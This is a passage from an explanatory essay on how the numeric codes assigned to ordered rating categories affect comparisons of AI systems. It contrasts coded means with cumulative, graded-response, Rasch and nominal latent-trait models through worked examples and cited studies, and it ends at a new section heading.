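The relative sizes of effects also depend heavily on the codes. In a survey of 1.2 million Americans, equally spaced codes imply that someone on the median income would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for the loss of satisfaction from unemployment. Codes with a cost of up to 0.20 give amounts from $186,000 to $312,000. A claim that one AI system improved twice as much as another would need the same check, even if recoding could not change which improved more.

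### Error rates, prediction and the order of means

Researchers defend equal codes on several grounds, some of which do not concern the winner. In *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*, Norman (2010) objected to reviewers who reject t-tests, correlations and regressions because the data come from ordered answers. According to *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, he used real and simulated data to argue that these methods are acceptable for ordinal data and generally more robust than the alternatives.

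This defence is about error rates. If two systems have the same distribution of ratings, their means are equal under any numeric coding, and a robust t-test will rarely report a difference. Fayers (2011), in *Alphas, betas and skewy distributions*, mostly agrees with Norman but adds that this robustness mainly concerns such false positives. With skewed data, a test that ignores the shape of the distribution may miss many real differences.

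Neither point helps to choose between A and B. Suppose each system had 10,000 independent ratings in the same proportions as before. B leads by about five standard errors with codes 1 to 5, but A leads by about four if "very poor" is coded as 0. Both tests can have exactly the right error rate, because each is a valid test of the difference in means under its own coding. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* more generally distinguishes Stevens's worries about measurement from the assumptions that statistical tests need.

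The example also shows that a small p-value does not guarantee that a result will hold under other codes. In Kaiser and Lepinteur's data, highly significant estimates were much harder to reverse, but among estimates with equally strong test statistics, those from larger samples were somewhat easier to reverse. A very large sample can make a tiny difference significant without making it less dependent on the codes, which matters for leaderboards that collect very many ratings.

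Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, defend numeric ratings of feelings on the grounds that they predict behaviour. They followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia, with about 700,000 observations. People less satisfied with their home, partner, job or health in one year were more likely to move, separate, change jobs or go into hospital, respectively, by the next.

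In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction number predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables. The margin was often small. For moving house in Germany, the two models explained 9.1% and 8.9% of the variation. The relationships were close to straight lines. Kaiser and Oswald note some curvature, but allowing for it improved the predictions very little.

This is good evidence that the ratings carry information and that equal codes are adequate for prediction, but weaker evidence about which of two means is higher. A straight line between satisfaction and moving house implies equal gaps in feeling only if each equal loss of satisfaction adds the same amount to the chance of moving. Most answers fell between 7 and 10 in Germany and Australia and between 4 and 7 in Britain, so a badly chosen code for a rare answer at the bottom of the scale would have little effect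 on the predictions overall. But it could change which of two systems has the higher mean if they differ mainly in how often they fail.

The slider experiments and the search for the least unequal codes directly address the order of means. They are the best defence of equal codes for comparing systems, provided the spacing people reported for life satisfaction is relevant to the ratings in question.

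### From life satisfaction to ratings of AI outputs

The cost calculation works unchanged for AI ratings because it needs only the share of ratings in each category. The problem also affects scales that don't measure feelings. Kaiser and Lepinteur examined scales for trust, attitudes to risk, political preferences and other subjects, and found that some recoding could reverse between 44% and 58% of the estimates, compared with 41% for wellbeing in the same group of journals.

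The range from 0.15 to 0.20 is harder to apply to shorter scales, because it comes from a scale with eleven numbered answers and the same cost means something different when there are fewer. Doubling one gap and leaving the others equal has a cost of 0.09 with eleven categories, 0.14 with seven and 0.20 with five. If people spaced five categories as unevenly, relative to the average gap, as they spaced the numbers from 0 to 10, the cost would be about 0.30 instead of 0.174. B's lead over A fails by either standard and C's lead over A passes both, but many real comparisons will fall between the two standards.

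Numbers from 0 to 10 may also encourage people to think in equal steps in a way that words like "fair" and "good" do not. Rating instructions for AI outputs can go further and define steps that are plainly different in kind. An example is the rubric from OpenAI's 2020 study of training models to summarise text, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reproduce. Raters scored each summary's accuracy from 1 to 7, and the rubric describes four of the scores:

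| Score | Accuracy of the summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | completely wrong, made up, or the exact opposite of the source |
| 4 | at least one substantial statement that the source does not support or that contradicts it |
| 5 | any such statement, however small |
| 7 | nothing incorrect and no misleading implications |

A summary with even one trivial unsupported detail can score no higher than 5. The step from 4 to 5 therefore depends on how serious an error is, while the step from 5 to 6 depends on whether the summary has any unsupported statements at all. The rubric doesn't describe 6, which is presumably for summaries that add nothing to the source but are still slightly misleading. The same study's coherence scale is more gradual, with 1 for a summary that is impossible to understand, 4 for one that is a bit hard to understand and 7 for one that is perfectly clear.

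Nothing in the wording of the accuracy scale suggests that the step from 5 to 6 equals the others, and how large it should be depends on how the summary will be used. Someone skimming the news may not mind a small invented detail, but someone who has to check every sentence before publishing the summary may care a great deal whether there is anything to correct.

Suppose one system always scores 5, while another scores 7 half the time and 2 the other half. With codes 1 to 7, their means are 5.0 and 4.5. If the gap between 5 and 6 is twice as large as each of the others, the means tie, and if it is any larger, the second system has the higher mean. Doubling that gap gives an unevenness of 0.14, which is below the average in the slider experiment. Spacing at the top of the scale is especially important in the OpenAI study, because most raters gave a large share of the summaries a 7 for accuracy.

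A researcher who studies life satisfaction wants codes that match the distances people feel between categories, but a developer may want codes that reflect the harm an answer can do, as in the earlier example of a dangerous dose. Very unequal codes can then be right even if every rater spaces the categories evenly. The developer can still usefully measure how far the codes would have to change before another system came out ahead, but should start from the codes that fit the intended use.

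## How does a latent-trait model score ordered categories?

Latent-trait models start with how a rater chooses a category rather than with numeric codes. They assume that she forms an impression of the answer's quality, which can fall anywhere on a continuous line, and picks the category whose section of the line contains that impression. Statisticians call the line latent because nobody observes it.

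### From a continuous quality to five categories

Let θ be a system's latent score, its position on the line. A single impression equals θ plus random noise, because outputs vary and raters waver. Five categories need four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, in increasing order, and a rating lies above boundary k when the impression exceeds τₖ. If F is the cumulative distribution of the noise, and the noise is symmetric around zero, then

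P(rating above boundary k) = F(θ − τₖ).

This kind of model is called a cumulative model, and the choice of F determines its link. Normal noise gives the ordered-probit model, and logistic noise, with F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), gives the ordered-logit model. The two usually fit about equally well.

The probability of a single category is the difference between two of these cumulative probabilities:

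P(category k) = F(θ − τₖ₋₁) − F(θ − τₖ).

The first term is 1 for the lowest category, and the second term is 0 for the highest. In the tutorial *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give an example with thresholds at −1 and 1, a latent score of 0 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The category between the thresholds has a probability of 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68.

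Syiem and Velloso explain how to derive thresholds from data. We can apply their method to system A from the running example, with A placed at θ = 0 and the same normal noise. "Very poor" makes up 2% of A's ratings, and 2% of a standard normal distribution lies below −2.05, so τ₁ is −2.05. The shares at or below "poor", "fair" and "good" are 12%, 68% and 98%, so the other thresholds are −1.17, 0.47 and 2.05. The "poor" interval is therefore 0.88 wide, while "fair" is 1.64 and "good" is 1.59.

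If a new version of A is 0.5 higher on the line and raters keep the same thresholds, the model predicts 0.5% "very poor", 4% "poor", 44% "fair", 45% "good" and 6% "excellent". A single change in θ shifts all five shares. With several systems, software estimates the thresholds and latent scores together instead of deriving the thresholds from one system.

### Raters with their own thresholds

Raters differ in how harsh they are and in how closely their ratings follow quality. The graded response model allows for both. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, developed it for tests in which an incomplete answer can earn partial credit, and noted that it also suits attitudes and preferences. For ratings of AI outputs, the outputs take the place of her examinees and the raters take the place of her test questions. In the logistic form, without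 her scaling constant,

P(rater j puts output i above boundary k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − τⱼₖ))).

Each rater has her own thresholds, and a severe rater has high thresholds. The discrimination aⱼ is a positive number that sets how sharply a rater's ratings change with quality. If it is close to zero, her ratings depend very little on the output's quality. Each rater has one discrimination for all her boundaries, so her cumulative curves never cross and no category gets a negative probability.

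Samejima applied the normal form of the model to 883 junior high school students near Tokyo. For one question, they had to find the rule behind a classification of figures and apply it to 18 more. She put students with all 18 correct in the top category, those with 17 in the next, those with 16 in the third and everyone else at the bottom. The thresholds were −0.15, −0.07 and 0.19, so the two middle categories were only 0.08 and 0.26 wide. On another question, which had three categories, the middle one was 0.81 wide. The model fitted both questions fairly well but a third one badly. She thought this might be because solving the third took several kinds of reasoning.

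She also proved that replacing a full response pattern with a total score, such as a coded mean, can never increase the information about θ and may reduce it. The proof assumes that the model is correct and its parameters are known, so it doesn't show that estimated latent scores beat coded means in practice.

### Fitting the model and fixing its scale

Samejima took the thresholds and discriminations as known. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, estimates them for language models that act as judges of text. The procedure starts with a rough guess at each judge's parameters and alternates between two steps:

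- For each output, compute how probable each value of θ on a fixed grid is, given the ratings and the current parameters.
- For each judge, adjust the discrimination and thresholds so that the model gives a higher probability to the ratings the judge actually gave, averaged over those values of θ.

The model has four thresholds and one discrimination parameter for each judge who uses five categories. Ahn also adds a penalty that pulls the discriminations of uninformative judges towards zero.

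The ratings can't determine the zero point or the unit of θ. The probabilities stay the same if we add 3 to every latent score and threshold, or if we double them all and halve every discrimination. Ahn fixes both the zero point and the unit by assuming that θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across outputs. Requiring positive discriminations also ensures that higher values of θ correspond to better outputs.

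To compare groups, an analyst can instead fix one group's mean at 0 and the standard deviation of the noise at 1. Bürkner and Vuorre do this with 829 Americans' opinions on government funding for stem-cell research, given in four categories from "definitely not fund" to "definitely fund". With religious moderates at 0, the thresholds are −1.25, −0.64 and 0.57. Religious liberals are 0.31 standard deviations more favourable than moderates, and fundamentalists are 0.24 less favourable.

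These conventions set the units, but they don't show that equal distances on the line are equal differences in quality. Samejima warned that without an outside measure, nobody can say whether one person's lead over a second is larger than the second's lead over a third.

### Why the codes drop out

To fit the model, software looks for the parameters that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to all the observed ratings together. If the ratings are independent given θ, the likelihood is a product with one factor per rating. A rating in the k-th category contributes

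F(a(θ − τₖ₋₁)) − F(a(θ − τₖ)),

with the a, θ and thresholds for that rater and output. The number k is the category's place in the order, and no code appears anywhere in the formula.

Suppose an analyst replaces the codes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. A "good" rating is now coded 8 instead of 4, but it is still in the fourth category, so its factor in the likelihood still uses the third and fourth thresholds. Every other rating also keeps its category, so the likelihood is the same function of the parameters and has its maximum in the same place. A Bayesian analysis multiplies the likelihood by a prior, a distribution that describes what is known about the parameters before the ratings are collected, so its results also stay the same unless the prior depends on the codes.

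Coded means, by contrast, depend on the numbers assigned to the categories. Changing the codes to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 raises A's mean from 3.20 to 5.18 and B's from 3.28 to 7.38, so B's lead grows from 0.08 to 2.20.

The proof covers only changes that keep every category separate and in order. Merging "very poor" with "poor" would change the fit. The numeric codes can also matter after the fit, when someone converts θ back to the rating scale. Ahn reports each output's expected rating under the model, with categories coded from 0 upwards. This conversion doesn't change how individual outputs rank, but the average of these scores over many outputs depends on the codes.

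### Scoring a single rating by hand

Suppose two raters use a three-point scale, and both have a discrimination of 1. The lenient rater has thresholds at −2 and 0, and the severe rater has thresholds at 0 and 2. To keep the arithmetic short, θ can only be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, with prior probabilities proportional to the standard normal density at those values.

The chance that the lenient rater gives an output the middle rating is 1/(1 + exp(−(θ + 2))) − 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). At θ = −1, this is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. Multiplying the chance at each θ by the prior and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each θ given that rating.

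| θ | Prior | Chance of a middle rating | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.381 | 0.060 |
| −1 | 0.244 | 0.462 | 0.326 |
| 0 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.442 |
| 1 | 0.244 | 0.222 | 0.156 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.101 | 0.016 |

The posterior mean is (−2 × 0.060) + (−1 × 0.326) + (1 × 0.156) + (2 × 0.016), or about −0.26. Samejima shows that if the prior is right, this mean is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. The severe rater's thresholds are the mirror image of the lenient rater's, so a middle rating from her gives +0.26. The same steps give a score for every rating:

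| Rating | From the lenient rater | From the severe rater |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| Middle | −0.26 | +0.26 |
| Top | +0.39 | +0.69 |

Here a middle rating from the severe rater scores nearly as high as a top rating from the lenient one, whereas a coded mean would count both raters' middle ratings as a 2. The steps between one rater's scores are also uneven, at 0.44 and 0.65 for the lenient rater. In effect, the model derives a separate set of codes for each rater from her thresholds, her discrimination and the prior.

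The score also depends on the rater's discrimination. If the lenient rater had the same thresholds but a discrimination of 2, her middle rating would give a score of −0.48 instead of −0.26, because it would be stronger evidence that the output's quality lies between her two thresholds.

### Systems A and B

In the simplest cumulative model for A and B, each system has its own θ, but both have the same thresholds and spread of noise. With logistic noise and A's θ fixed at 0, the best-fitting θ for B is about 0.29. The odds that a rating lies above any given boundary are then about 1.33 times as high for B as for A.

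This lead is only about 0.16 standard deviations of the noise, and its standard error would be about 0.26 with 100 ratings per system. But no order-preserving recoding can change the lead. For example, coding "very poor" as 0 puts A ahead on coded means but doesn't change this fit.

Samejima's formulas help explain why B comes out ahead. In the logistic model, the log of the probability of a rating in category k changes with θ at the rate

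a × (probability of a lower category − probability of a higher category).

If A and B have the same θ and a equals 1, the best-fitting probabilities are the shares of each category among all 200 ratings. Each of B's ratings is then evidence for a higher θ for B in proportion to the share of all ratings below it, and for a lower θ in proportion to the share above it. When we add this evidence up over B's ratings, the comparisons of B's ratings with one another cancel, leaving only the comparisons with A's.

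Pairing each rating of B with each rating of A gives 10,000 pairs. B's rating is higher in 4,392 of them (44%), lower in 3,564 (36%) and equal in 2,044 (20%), the same percentages found earlier. The sum is (4,392 − 3,564)/200 = 4.14. It is positive, so moving B up improves the fit. Because the likelihood has a single peak, the best estimate for B lies above A.

The Wilcoxon rank-sum test uses the same count of wins and losses and, unlike the signed-rank test, never subtracts one code from another. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) defines rank tests as those that depend only on the ranks of the observations, whereas an ordinal model also describes how the ratings arise. For two systems, though, this logistic model always gives the higher θ to the one that wins more pairings. It therefore shares the weakness of the win-loss count, which treats a win by one category the same as a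 win by four.

The description of how the ratings arise is also poor in this case:

| Share of ratings | A, actual | A, fitted | B, actual | B, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Poor" or better | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| "Fair" or better | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| "Good" or better | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| "Excellent" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The fitted share of ratings above each of the four boundaries is higher for B, although A actually leads at the lower two. The fitted shares of "very poor" ratings are 11% for A and 9% for B, but the actual shares are 2% and 18%. The model can't reproduce this pattern because it shifts the distribution along the line without changing its spread, and cumulative distributions that differ only by a shift never cross. Schroeder and Yitzhaki pointed out this weakness in the usual models for ordered answers. B's lead no longer depends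 on the numeric codes, but it comes from a model that underestimates B's share of "very poor" ratings by half.

### False alarms, misses and reversals

The best-known argument against equal codes comes from psychology and rests largely on differences in spread. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) examined every article in three leading psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the usual name for scales of agreement. All the articles that analysed ordinal data used metric models, which are methods such as the t-test that treat codes as measurements. There were 68 articles, according to the teaching notes *Ordinal Models*.

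In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Liddell and Kruschke show that metric models can find a difference where none exists, miss a real one or put two groups in the wrong order. They illustrate all three errors with a graph of the coded mean against the mean and standard deviation of the latent distribution. An invented example with four systems shows how these errors arise. Impressions are normally distributed, the codes run from 1 to 5 and the thresholds are evenly spaced at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

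| System | Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Coded mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 4.50 | 1 | 4.32 |
| K | 4.50 | 3 | 3.72 |
| L | 5.00 | 3 | 3.93 |
| M | 6.05 | 3 | 4.32 |

J and K have the same latent mean, but with enough ratings a t-test on the coded ratings would find a higher mean for J, which is a false alarm. M's latent mean is much higher than J's, but their coded means are equal, so the test would miss the difference. L has a higher latent mean than J but a lower coded mean, which is a reversal.

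The false alarm arises at the top of the scale. Every impression above 4.5 becomes a 5, however far above it is, so K gets no extra credit for its very best outputs, while its worst outputs still fall several categories and lower the mean. Unequal gaps are not the cause, because the thresholds here are evenly spaced. Changing the numeric codes would not remove the false alarm either, because J's ratings dominate K's.

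An ordinal model can still make these errors. If ratings of J and L are paired at random, J's is higher 35% of the time and L's 31%, so the logistic model with equal spreads would also put J first. To recover L's lead, a model has to let the spread differ between systems. Bürkner and Vuorre list unequal latent variances as one of three reasons why metric models fail, along with unequal distances between categories and ratings that are far from normally distributed. They add that software has to fix one group's variance before it can estimate the others.

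Liddell and Kruschke also compared the methods on star ratings of films. For one pair of films, the t-test and the ordered-probit model pointed strongly in opposite directions, and the ordered-probit model matched the actual distribution of stars much better. Some of the disagreement might have arisen because the t-test is frequentist and their ordered-probit model is Bayesian. *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018) therefore repeats the film analysis with a Bayesian metric model of the same structure and reaches the same conclusions. Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal questions doesn't remove the errors.

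The examples with known latent means prove that the errors can happen. The film ratings are weaker evidence, because nobody knows the true order of the two films. A better fit shows that a normal distribution cut at thresholds describes the stars better than a normal distribution of the stars, but the order of the latent means is still only as trustworthy as the assumption that latent quality is normally distributed. One pair of films also can't show how often the choice of method changes a conclusion in practice.

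### Reanalyses in human-computer interaction

Syiem and Velloso make a similar case for their own field. In the 94 papers they reviewed, 319 of the 527 tests they could classify treated ordinal codes as measurements, and only 10 analyses used a cumulative model. To show what such a model adds, they fitted one with normal noise to two published data sets.

The first came from a study by Fitton and colleagues, who taught people a puzzle in virtual reality. Some learners solved it themselves and others watched an avatar solve it, which in one condition was modelled on the learner. Fitton and colleagues had used analysis of variance and found no significant differences in how useful people thought the training was or in any part of a nine-item workload questionnaire.

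The cumulative model gave the same result for usefulness. Under this model, people who watched an avatar of themselves reported less physical demand on the workload questionnaire than active learners, by 0.68 standard deviations (p = 0.019), and more stress, by 0.60 (p = 0.037). Syiem and Velloso attribute the new result for physical demand to the distribution of the ratings. Most people who watched their own avatar answered between 0 and 3, but a cluster of 13s raised their coded mean and hid the difference.

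This is modest evidence that the choice of model changed the conclusion. With nine items and three comparisons each, one or two of the 27 tests would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the training method made no difference. The analysis of variance also tested for any difference among the four conditions, rather than a difference between active learning and one other condition. Syiem and Velloso call the disagreement minor. When they compared physical demand in the two conditions with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which for two groups is equivalent to the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, the difference wasn't significant. That test doesn't depend on the numeric codes either, so the coding alone can't explain why the two analyses disagree.

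In the second data set, from a study by Chen and colleagues, 30 people followed exercise videos on a display whose height was fixed, adjusted by hand or automatically adjusted. Everyone rated all three conditions, so the model gave each person a shift on the latent line, much like a rater's severity. Ratings of physical demand were 0.76 higher with manual than with automatic adjustment (p = 0.008). The shifts had a standard deviation of 1.37, so people differed from one another more than the conditions did.

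Chen and colleagues had analysed weighted scores instead of the raw ratings, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts theirs. The result does show a practical limit of these models. An 11-option scale has ten thresholds, but the software could estimate only seven because too few people used the extreme options. Ratings of a system that almost never fails would cause the same problem, since estimating the threshold next to "very poor" requires some "very poor" ratings.

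Syiem and Velloso assumed equal latent spreads in both reanalyses for simplicity, although they explain how to relax the assumption. Their results therefore don't show how often the unequal spreads that caused Liddell and Kruschke's reversals occur in human-computer interaction.

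## Do Rasch models escape equal spacing?

A cumulative model does not give each category a fixed number of points. Rasch models, a second family of latent-trait models, also do not use the analyst's numeric codes, but their formula makes the steps between categories equal. They matter for AI ratings because one of them, the many-facet Rasch model, is among the most widely used models for adjusting for harsh and lenient raters, according to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026).

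### One equation, three models

Rasch-family models compare two neighbouring categories at a time. If a rater chose either "fair" or "good", how likely is it that she chose "good"? In the fullest of the three standard models,

log [P(category k + 1) / P(category k)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ,

where θ is the output's quality, δ the difficulty of the criterion, α the severity of the rater and τₖ the threshold at boundary k. One extra unit of quality adds 1 to the log-odds of the higher category, and it does so at every boundary.

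Andrich's 1978 rating scale model uses one set of thresholds for all criteria and has no severity term. Masters's 1982 partial credit model gives each criterion its own thresholds, which suits a form whose options are worded differently for accuracy and tone. Linacre added severity in 1989 to get the many-facet model.

A threshold in these models is the point at which two neighbouring categories are equally likely, after allowing for difficulty and severity. In a cumulative model, thresholds instead divide a continuous scale of impressions into sections. *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019) points out that this difference makes the Rasch parameters harder to interpret, because nobody has found an account of how a rater would arrive at her answer that is as simple as the cumulative one.

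### Why equally spaced totals decide the order

Adding up the equation over the boundaries below category k gives

log [P(category k) / P(category 1)] = (k − 1)(θ − δ − α) − (τ₁ + … + τₖ₋₁).

The quality θ is multiplied by k − 1, the category's rank when we count from zero. Let T be the sum of these ranks over all the ratings of one output. If the ratings are independent given θ, the log-likelihood is

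θT − h(θ) + terms without θ,

where h depends on which raters and criteria were involved but not on the ratings they gave. The individual ratings affect the estimate of θ only through T. Statisticians call T a sufficient statistic, because once we know it (and the other parameters), the individual ratings hold no further information about θ.

The best-fitting θ makes the model's expected total equal T. The expected total rises with θ, so a higher T means a higher θ. If the same raters score every output on the same criteria, h is the same for every output, and ranking by θ gives the same order as ranking by T. Using the codes 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4 adds the same amount to every total, so ranking by ordinary coded means also gives this order.

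If two raters both give one output a 3, and give another a 1 and a 5, each output totals 6. Every model in the Rasch family then scores them equally, whatever the thresholds, difficulties and severities. If the lowest category is coded 0 instead of 1, the totals become 6 and 5, and the first output ranks higher. An analyst who considers a "very poor" answer disastrous can't express that in a Rasch model by changing the codes, because the model uses only the categories' ranks.

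Thresholds do change the distances between scores. The table shows the best-fitting θ for an output rated by two raters of average severity on a five-category scale. The lower three thresholds are −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 in both columns.

| Total of the two ratings (codes 1 to 5) | θ if the top threshold is 1.5 | θ if the top threshold is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
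| 9 | 2.05 | 3.19 |

The order is the same in both columns. The distances start to matter when someone averages θ over outputs. With the top threshold at 1.5, two outputs with totals of 7 and 9 have a mean θ of 1.30, while two outputs with totals of 8 have a mean of 1.17, although their coded means are equal. (A total of 10 has no finite best-fitting θ, so software needs a prior or some other adjustment for outputs that get only top ratings.)

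A Rasch-family model with one θ per system must rank system B above system A, because B's 100 ratings add up to 328 and A's add up to 320. B's θ is higher by about 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.12.

The cumulative model also put B ahead, but for a different reason, and the two models can rank A and B differently. If three of B's "good" ratings had been "very poor" instead, B's total would be 319, and the Rasch-family model would put A ahead. The cumulative model with equal spreads would still put B ahead, because B would win 42% of random pairings and lose 39%. Neither model uses the analyst's codes, but the choice between them determines whether A or B comes out ahead, much as the choice of codes did before.

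### Adjusting for severity

Ranking outputs by θ can give a different order from ranking them by total score when the outputs have different raters. For example, on a three-category scale with thresholds at −1 and 1, two lenient raters (severity −1) give output P a 2 and a 3, and two severe raters (severity 1) give output Q a 2 and a 2. P has the higher total, but its best-fitting θ is 0.27, compared with 1.00 for Q.

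The many-facet Rasch model can adjust for rater severity, which is an advantage over coded means. But the lenient and severe groups must have rated some of the same outputs, or the model can't tell a harsh rater from a bad batch of outputs. The adjustment also assumes that raters differ only in severity. Mignemi and colleagues note that the model treats all raters as equally consistent and all criteria as equally discriminating, which may be unrealistic.

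Generalised versions relax these assumptions by giving each rater or criterion its own discrimination. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) shows that the total in the generalised partial credit model multiplies each rank by its item's discrimination before adding the ranks up. Suppose raters take the place of items, and the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second a discrimination of 1. A 5 from the first rater and a 1 from the second then earn 2 × 4 + 0 = 8 points, and two 3s earn 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. With the 5 and the 1 swapped, the total would be 4 and the two 3s would win. The tie is broken only because the first rater counts for more, and each rater's own steps are still equal.

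### The case for requiring equal steps

Supporters of Rasch models see equal steps as a condition of measurement. Their main argument is that a comparison of two outputs should not depend on which raters or criteria we used, a property called invariance.

In the two-category case, suppose a rater judges outputs i and j as "acceptable" or "not acceptable" and accepts exactly one of them. Under the Rasch model, her severity cancels out of the probability that she accepted i, which is given by the Bradley-Terry formula with θᵢ and θⱼ as the scores. Strict and lenient raters therefore give evidence about the same difference. With more than two categories, conditioning on totals removes the other parameters in a similar way. Statisticians proved in the 1970s that, given a certain condition on the order of the scores, only equally spaced scoring gives a single sufficient statistic that doesn't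 depend on the item parameters.

*Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* describes the Rasch model as the necessary and sufficient means of turning ordinal counts into linear measures. On this view, the data must fit the model. If they don't, the analyst should look for faults in the questions, the raters or the concept rather than add parameters to improve the fit.

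One technical reply comes from *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020), which says that sufficient statistics help when an analyst estimates parameters conditionally but are less important under marginal estimation. Marginal estimation averages over an assumed distribution of θ, as the procedure in the previous section did.

A second reply seems to me more damaging for this use. Invariance is a good reason to want a model in which severity cancels, but it is no reason to think that avoiding a "very poor" answer is worth exactly as much as turning a "good" one into an "excellent" one. Anyone choosing between A and B has to settle that question, and a strict Rasch analyst may not be able to help. Like the cumulative model, a Rasch-family model predicts slightly more "very poor" ratings for A than for B, although B has nine times as many. By Rasch standards, this misfit means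 the ratings don't measure the two systems on one scale.

### Estimating the category scores

The alternative is to let the data set the steps. In Bock's nominal response model of 1972, each category has its own score sₖ, and

log [P(category k + 1) / P(category k)] = (sₖ₊₁ − sₖ)θ + a constant for that boundary.

A Rasch-family model is the special case in which every difference sₖ₊₁ − sₖ equals 1. In the nominal model, an output's θ depends on the sum of the estimated scores, so comparing two 3s with a 1 and a 5 means comparing 2s₃ with s₁ + s₅.

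The category scores are estimated from the ratings that different raters give the same output, so each output needs several ratings. If outputs that get a "very poor" from one rater also do much worse with other raters than outputs that get a "poor", the gap between the two scores will be large. The gap reflects how much each category tells us about the latent score, not how harmful the outputs are. When only one rater in ten notices that an answer is dangerous, the score for "very poor" may end up close to the score for "poor".

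Vista (2018), in *Measuring religious morality using very limited poll responses*, estimated such scores from an American telephone poll with 1,494 usable respondents. Three questions asked whether contraception, divorce and abortion are morally acceptable, morally wrong, not a moral issue or dependent on the situation. The fourth asked how often people attend religious services. Rescaled to run from 0 to 5, the estimated scores for attendance are:

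| Answer | Equally spaced score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 0.00 |
| seldom | 1 | 0.10 |
| a few times a year | 2 | 0.75 |
| once or twice a month | 3 | 1.82 |
| once a week | 4 | 3.37 |
| more than once a week | 5 | 5.00 |

"Never" and "seldom" are almost the same answer for this purpose, and the top gap is about 16 times the bottom one.

Vista also tested the effect of changing the codes, making two changes at once. For the moral questions, "not a moral issue" and "morally acceptable" swapped places in the order. For attendance, the order stayed the same, but the codes went from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 to 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7. Vista then compared the fit of three models before and after the changes, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Lower AIC values are better, and a difference above 10 counts as strong evidence.

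| Model | AIC before | AIC after |
|---|---|---|
| graded response | 14,527.03 | 14,246.36 |
| unfolding | 17,211.51 | 14,474.68 |
| nominal response | 14,199.43 | 14,199.37 |

(In an unfolding model, people can reject a statement because it is too strong or too weak for them.) Vista concludes that the first two models are sensitive to coding and the nominal model isn't. But reordering categories is different from renumbering them. Renumbering alone can't affect the graded response model, so the whole change of 281 points must come from the reordering. Neither change affects the nominal model, because it treats categories as names.

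The results also suggest that getting the order right mattered more than freeing the scores. After the swap, the nominal model was still 47 points better than the graded response model on AIC, but the graded response model was 6 points better on BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily.

García-Pérez (2017), in *An Analysis of (Dis)Ordered Categories, Thresholds, and Crossings in Difference and Divide-by-Total*, argues that only a model without a built-in order can test whether categories are in the right order, but warns that such models often give spurious results. Systems A and B are an extreme example. With one θ per system, the nominal model can reproduce all ten shares perfectly, but only by ranking the categories, from lowest to highest, as "fair", "good", "poor", "very poor" and "excellent". "Very poor" is next to "excellent" because B has far more of both than A. The latent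 score then measures how erratic a system is, which cannot be detected from the perfect fit.

### When thresholds come out of order

Rasch-family thresholds don't have to increase from one boundary to the next. When they don't increase, analysts call them disordered. In the running example, fitting the model to A and B together gives thresholds of −0.07, −1.24, 0.48 and 0.54, so the first is higher than the second.

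The thresholds are disordered because "poor" is hardly more common than the category below it and much rarer than the one above. Over both systems, 20 ratings are "very poor", 22 are "poor" and 78 are "fair". "Poor" is not the most likely rating at any value of θ. *Rating Scales, Disordering and Inferential Falsification* attributes such disorder to a category that covers only a narrow interval of the latent scale. *Rasch-Andrich Thresholds and Rasch-Thurstone Thresholds* adds that each of these thresholds describes only two categories, so the thresholds can take any order. The thresholds of a cumulative model fitted to the same ratings are always in order.

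Researchers disagree about what disordered thresholds mean. Some hold that the order of the categories should be an empirical finding, and that disordered thresholds show the options are not working as intended. Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012), in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, reply that the order of the thresholds does not determine the order of the categories. When the data fit the model, they argue, the categories are in order even if the thresholds are not, and disordered thresholds reflect the relative numbers of answers in each category. The equation supports them, because higher quality raises the odds of the higher of any two neighbouring categories, whatever the value of τₖ. García-Pérez similarly notes that no parameter of an ordered model can contradict the order its user assumed.

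Disordered thresholds are a sign that raters rarely use some middle category, which may mean the form has too many options or an unclear label. They don't prove that raters have the categories in the wrong order. Ordered thresholds don't show that the steps are equal either, because the model assumes equal steps before it estimates any threshold.

The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring categories, which reintroduces the choice of codes. Merging "very poor" with "poor" puts the thresholds of the running example in order, but it also sets the gap between those categories to zero. This raises B's lead from 8 points to 24, because A loses the credit for having fewer "very poor" answers. If "very poor" covers dangerous advice, the merged scale no longer separates it from dull writing. *Andrich Thresholds*, a manual page for the Rasch software package Winsteps, warns that merging categories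 differently for different items changes how the original raw scores correspond to the Rasch measures, so outputs with different raw scores can get the same measure.

### Hate speech rated by people and by language models

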